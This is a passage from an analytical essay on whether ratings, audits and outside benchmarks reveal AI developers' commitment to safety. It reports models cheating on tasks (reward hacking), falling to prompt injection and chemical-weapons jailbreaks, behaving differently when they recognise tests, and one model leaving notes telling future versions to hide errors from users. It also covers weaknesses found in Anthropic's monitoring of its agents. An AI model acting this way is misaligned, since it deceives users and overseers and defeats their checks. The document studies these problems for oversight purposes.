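SaferAI has also scored the frameworks of five companies in the institute's index. Of these five, both raters rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, and differ only on whether Google DeepMind or Meta comes third.

In the worked example, a developer that passes one rating has a 64% chance of being committed. Passing a second, independent rating of the same accuracy raises that to 83%, but if the second rating just repeats the first, the probability stays at 64%. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and also drew on evidence SaferAI had collected. Its reviewers gave their own grades, and several frameworks had changed since SaferAI scored them, so the second rating isn't just a copy. But if SaferAI's criteria leave out something important, the institute's probably do too. The agreement between the two ratings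 suggests that different people who read similar evidence reach similar conclusions. It is much weaker evidence that what they read reveals which companies are committed.

Ratings tend to agree less when they differ more in what they cover and how they measure it. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The economists traced 56% of the disagreement to differences in how the agencies measured the same things, 38% to differences in what they covered, and only 6% to differences in the weights they used.

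If AI ratings work in a similar way, how the institute and SaferAI measure each quality matters more than the reviewers' weights. The disagreement between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch over Meta and Google DeepMind looks like a difference in coverage. An independent rating of frameworks would need its own criteria and its own reading of the documents. Its scores would probably differ more from SaferAI's, but readers could learn more from the scores that matched.

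Berg and his co-authors also found a *rater effect*, meaning that an agency's overall view of a company influenced how it scored that company on particular points. A similar effect could partly explain why Anthropic leads five of the index's six domains. A reviewer who admires the company's research might read its framework generously. Anthropic may also be better in all five, and only the reviewers' confidential grades could help readers distinguish between these explanations.

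### What raters choose to reveal

Raters have their own interests. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier that can discover a seller's quality, charges sellers for its certificate, and decides in advance how much of its findings to share with buyers. He showed that a certifier without competitors may earn the most by telling buyers only that a seller meets a minimum standard.

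If readers knew the truth, the three developers with good, middling and poor practices would earn rewards of 8, 5 and 2. If a certifier gives all three the same certificate, and readers assume that a developer without one is poor, a certified developer gets the average reward of 5 and an uncertified one gets 2. Each will therefore pay up to 3 for the certificate, and the certifier earns 9. If it published exact scores instead, the poor developer would gain nothing from certification and wouldn't pay. The certifier could charge the other two 3 each and earn only 6. Certifying only the good and middling developers would also earn it 9, since each would pay 4.5, but readers still couldn't tell those two apart.

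Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. A good developer has reason to switch to a certifier that will distinguish it from middling developers.

The institute's published method involves no fee from the companies, so the institute lacks this reason to blur its grades, and it publishes overall scores to two decimal places. But it also campaigns for stronger action on AI risks, and low grades for the whole industry support that campaign. One indicator records whether a company endorsed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and another tracks how the company engages with AI safety legislation. A company that cares about severe risks but thinks a particular bill or a general ban is a mistake would tend to score lower.

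The institute also depends on companies to answer its survey. A company that expects a bad grade whatever it says may not answer, leaving less evidence for the next edition. This gives the institute some reason to treat cooperative companies gently, although the index shows no obvious sign of it. All five companies that answered received sharp criticism.

### Mistral's objection and the institute's replies

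Mistral disputed its last place, telling the news agency AFP that the method was designed for closed models and penalizes open-weight ones, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral argued that companies that download an open-weight model decide how to tune and deploy it, and can build safety controls that suit their circumstances.

One indicator is whether a developer stops users from training a model further to remove its safeguards. A company can do this for a model that runs on its own servers, but hardly for one that anyone can download. Mistral also leaves its customers some decisions that Anthropic makes itself, so an index of developers' practices may miss safeguards that customers add.

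But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish many open-weight models, and all three ranked above Mistral. Open weights might help explain why all four companies are in the bottom five, but not why Mistral ranked below the other three. A company that publishes open-weight models can also still publish a whistleblowing policy or answer a survey.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had expected more from Mistral because Europe has been a leader in AI safety. He told AFP that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about its survey without an answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The lack of a reply explains some of the missing evidence, but it doesn't address the point about open weights. Mistral said it complies with the EU's AI Act, which may be true but doesn't show that it does more than the law requires.

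The institute partly answers other criticisms in its own report. It says it chose indicators that let it identify meaningful differences between companies despite limited public information. It defends discretionary weights as a way to use the reviewers' expertise, but accepts that they make grades less consistent across reviewers and domains. One reviewer complained that the current-harms domain was not a fully representative assessment, and the institute agreed that readers should treat its benchmark results as a floor.

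### Have ratings changed what companies do?

Alaga and colleagues hoped that public grades would start a "race to the top", as companies tried to avoid poor grades or to be the best. Grades could have this effect even if they were a weak signal of a developer's commitment, because less committed developers might also improve their frameworks to get better grades. Alaga and colleagues offered the race as a possibility and presented no evidence that it had happened.

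Meta is one candidate, having risen from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 index after publishing a fuller framework in April. But Meta had also reshuffled its leadership, and the reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI afterward. The institute connects the new and updated frameworks at Meta and four other companies to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

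DeepSeek is a more striking case, at least in its timing. In July 2026 the institute advised it to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, and in December it published a policy that set up an ethics committee. European law is at least as likely to explain the policy, though, because enforcement began between those dates. DeepSeek also hadn't answered the institute's survey, so it had shown little interest in its grade. The institute gave Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral the same advice, and none of them is known to have followed it yet.

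Other evidence counts against a race to the top. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four received lower grades, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved. Numerical thresholds are still rare, though the institute criticized this weakness in earlier editions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pause commitments despite being graded. Their frameworks might have become even weaker without the index, but there is no comparable group of ungraded companies to test this.

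No published study appears to trace a change in a company's hiring or sales to one of these ratings. *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and other outlets have covered past editions of the index, so some recruits and customers have probably seen the grades, but that doesn't show that the grades changed their decisions. Evidence of an effect might be that a smaller share of candidates accept a company's job offers after it gets a bad grade, or that a purchasing department requires a minimum grade from its suppliers.

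Regulation has visibly influenced the index. The institute gave its reviewers summaries of the EU's Code and of laws in California, New York and Illinois to show what companies already have to do. Legislators could use the grades to decide which companies to inspect first, but there is no public sign that any have.

Changes that no law requires would be a clearer test. California makes large developers give their staff an anonymous way to report dangers, but it doesn't make them publish their whistleblowing policies. By June 2026, only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published theirs. If several of the other seven published theirs soon after a bad grade for governance, legal deadlines would be a much weaker explanation for that than they are for safety frameworks.

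## Audits and independent model tests as evidence beyond the documents

Outsiders can't tell whether Google ran the additional evaluations it claimed for its updated Deep Think mode. Grading Google's framework more carefully wouldn't show this, because the wording of the promise is the same whether or not anyone kept it. An auditor inside Google could check the test logs to see which model the staff had tested and whether they tested it before the release.

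An auditor can also test whether safeguards work. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A framework could describe those systems accurately without revealing the vulnerabilities. Checking whether decisions followed the framework is harder. If an executive must read the test results before approving a release, the auditor needs to know when she received them and when she signed off, and should probably interview someone who disagreed with her.

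Outsiders have rarely had such access. Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since the first half of 2023. By 2025 Anthropic was sharing more, and METR (2025) reviewed an unredacted draft of the company's report on the risk that its models might sabotage human plans. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic's own tests and observations, and METR didn't expect its methods to work against a developer that tried to game the review.

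### One audit, from invitation to publication

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was much more thorough. It measured the pace of research rather than compliance with the framework, but one of the framework's thresholds depends on that pace.

Anthropic chose its own auditor by inviting METR. METR then concentrated on a few questions, including whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any increase was due to AI. A developer can narrow an audit when its questions are set, without hiding anything. For instance, a company with poor security could invite a study of its research speed rather than its security.

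Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR interviewed Anthropic staff and worked with internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress had sped up 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by including the unreleased models. A developer that withheld its newest models could have kept the lower figure without falsifying any data.

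METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

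These findings bear on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One test for that threshold is whether the pace of progress has doubled. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose colleagues did the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is just short of double, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger than it is. Still, the audit gives outsiders an estimate they can dispute, so they don't have to take Anthropic's word.

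METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information before publication, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but a developer hiding bad news could give the same reason.

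The published conclusion somewhat embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slower pace in September. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. Allowing this report was therefore weaker evidence of commitment than allowing a report about missing safeguards would have been.

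### When accepting an auditor separates developers

Voluntary access for auditors can separate committed developers from less committed ones if the less committed have more to lose from scrutiny. Suppose readers assume that any developer with an auditor is committed, so it receives the full reward of 10 from the worked example. Hosting the auditor uses staff time worth 1. The auditor finds a serious shortfall at 10% of committed developers and 70% of the others, and publishing the shortfall reduces the developer's payoff by 15.

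A committed developer then expects to give up 2.5 and comes out 7.5 ahead. A less committed one expects to give up 11.5, so it refuses an auditor. But if developers can keep half the adverse findings out of the reports, the less committed developer expects to give up only 6.25, so it accepts an auditor too.

Once every developer has an auditor, having one is no longer evidence of commitment, so readers can learn only from the audit findings. How much they learn depends on what auditors can publish, assuming the same figures and a prior of 40%.

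| Adverse findings that reach the public | Posterior after a report without one | Posterior after a report with one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 9% |
| Half | 49% | 9% |
| None | 40% | Never happens |

An audit with no published findings may still make a developer safer by showing managers what to fix, but it gives no information to recruits or customers.

The middle row assumes that readers can't distinguish a clean report from a censored one. If the auditor is allowed to say that the developer removed something important, readers can treat the removal as a bad sign. A right to object publicly to redactions can therefore preserve much of an audit's value as a signal, even if the evidence stays secret.

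### Audits that the law requires

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. They must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

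The auditor must judge whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are any material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must respect the developer's confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must publish a summary of the results. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, says a redacted report is also public, while MS Law Group says the redacted version goes to regulators. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

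In 2028, the law will require every developer it covers to hire an auditor, so hiring one will reveal nothing about those developers. The audit summaries could distinguish them, but auditors, like prosecutors, will find it harder to fault a vague framework than a precise one. The auditor's duty to look for material gaps could correct this if auditors count a vague promise as a gap. Until 2028, a developer could still distinguish itself by commissioning such an audit and publishing the full result.

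In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CIO Dive reports that he signed it together with SB 813, which covers how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. An earlier version of AB 1405 banned conflicts of interest and unauthorized disclosure, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025). LegiPlex, also describing the bill before it passed, says auditors would submit their reports to the company they had audited.

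A registry of auditors can make an audit more believable, though the registry can't by itself signal anything about a developer. It helps most if its standards exclude auditors that a careless developer would otherwise choose.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did after promising embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on the day Amodei published his proposal. Since both made the pledge, any lasting difference between the companies on this point has to come from how each has kept it.

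Anthropic started with the consulting company Accenture. In October it added six METR employees, who have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted text.

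Not every evaluator at Anthropic gets such terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. The six researchers with employee-level access can examine only part of a company this size. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compared them with the much larger teams of examiners at big banks and advised readers to treat their findings as results from a pilot program.

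OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and is free to decide what to investigate. It will also check whether OpenAI's monitoring recognizes such behaviour, though the companies were still discussing the scope of that part.
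- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to find problems during training.
- Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide on a release.

Transluce's plan for 2027 comes closest to checking whether decisions follow a framework.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains most of the restrictions a developer could want. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on, and can talk only to employees OpenAI has selected. OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally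 confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't have an employee's access. On the published terms, he seems right. A less committed developer would find Apollo's terms easier to accept than METR's terms at Anthropic, so the METR terms are the better signal of commitment. But the difference is modest evidence, because Anthropic had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and became more flexible only during the negotiations.

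### The auditor in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls work.

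Under the accord, the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that there is no common testing method. The companies will develop standards together at regular meetings.

Signing the accord is close to a pure case of pooling. The signatories include Anthropic, which came first in the Future of Life Institute's index, and xAI, which got an F. Both can choose their own auditor and have it report to their own directors. Outsiders will learn something only if a company publishes more than the accord requires, and that publication would be the signal. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. The agreements go further than the accord requires, because Apollo will publish two reports.

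### What the Frontier Hazard Tracker measures

Outsiders can also test the finished models, often without help from their developers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish every result, but keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Many of the attacks come from public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave. In the November competition, 5.7 million attempts produced 157,308 successes, a rate of 2.8%.

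One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, which means cheating to complete a task instead of doing the work. Gray Swan gives an AI agent 25 ordinary scenarios and calculates the share of runs in which it cheats. The table combines results from the tracker's page with results iAfrica reported at the launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
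| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The ranking changes with the benchmark. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers with 15 tries compromised it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

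The benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons are the closest to what safety frameworks cover. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if every attempt had the same independent chance, they would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one.

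### From a model's behaviour to its developer's commitment

These tests provide evidence that no framework can, but they measure individual models rather than the developer. Google DeepMind's models range from 8% to 63% on the same cheating test, while the company's commitment to safety presumably doesn't vary that much from one model to the next. A reader who had seen only Gemini 3.8 Flash's result would have judged the company very differently from one who had seen only Gemini 4 Neon's.

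Commercial interest explains some good results as well as a commitment to safety does. Customers don't want an agent that fakes its work or obeys a stranger's hidden instructions, so even a developer with no interest in severe risks would try to fix those faults. Resistance to requests about chemical weapons is somewhat better evidence of commitment, since few paying customers would miss the answers or notice the protection. But that resistance also depends on skill and money, so a committed developer with a small budget might score badly. Mistral's objection about open-weight models applies to these tests too.

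Different tests can also produce conflicting results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its own test of cheating in October 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok cheated 75% of the time or more. Any OpenAI model in that test must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, yet OpenAI's newest models lead Gray Swan's table at about 1%. OpenAI may have improved its models by November, or the two tests may measure different kinds of cheating. Anthropic did well and xAI did badly on both tests, which makes those two results more reliable.

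A bigger problem is that models sometimes recognize tests. Apollo and OpenAI found that models may then behave differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests, and cheats on 1% of the tests it recognizes and 20% of all other tasks. Its measured cheating rate would be 4.8%. A model that cheats 5% of the time on both tests and ordinary tasks would rank below it, despite cheating a quarter as often in customer use. Keeping the test items private prevents memorization, but a model may still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

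Evaluators with access to training records have a better chance of catching a model that hides errors. OpenAI found, for example, that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider who tests only the finished model might see no errors and conclude that there were none.

Even without such concealment, test results may not apply in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific conditions of the test.

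### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

In nearly all of these arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose five auditors each have a 30% chance of passing a careless developer, independently of one another. If the developer can find out in advance how each is likely to judge it, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one that would pass it. A ban on financial interests doesn't prevent this, because an auditor can be lenient without owning shares in the developer. Licensing might remove the most lenient auditors. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee auditors, but developers would still choose among the licensed ones.

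Avani Desai, who runs the assurance company Schellman, also sees a gap in the accord. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but that doesn't invalidate her question.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the auditor | What outsiders should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Developer | At least a summary |
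| METR inside Anthropic | Under way since October | Anthropic | Findings, with redactions METR can challenge |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Agreed in November | OpenAI | Two reports, possibly without key evidence |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer | Only what the company publishes |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Online | Gray Swan tests models on its own initiative | All results, but not the test items |

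Payment creates a different problem. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture clearly does, since it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. METR takes no payment from developers and is funded by donations, but it accepts free use of their models and needs their permission to continue its deepest work. METR could therefore lose access if it published a harsh report.

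Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also sells services to developers it rates. It named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users when it raised $40 million in May (Gray Swan, 2026). Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models lead the cheating benchmark, so a sceptic could suspect favouritism. However, Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia and still published some very poor results for Nvidia's models. Another laboratory could settle the doubt by repeating the tests, but it would need access to the private test items.

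Developers don't control all the evidence about their conduct. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a trial could make public internal records that OpenAI would not have offered to an evaluator.
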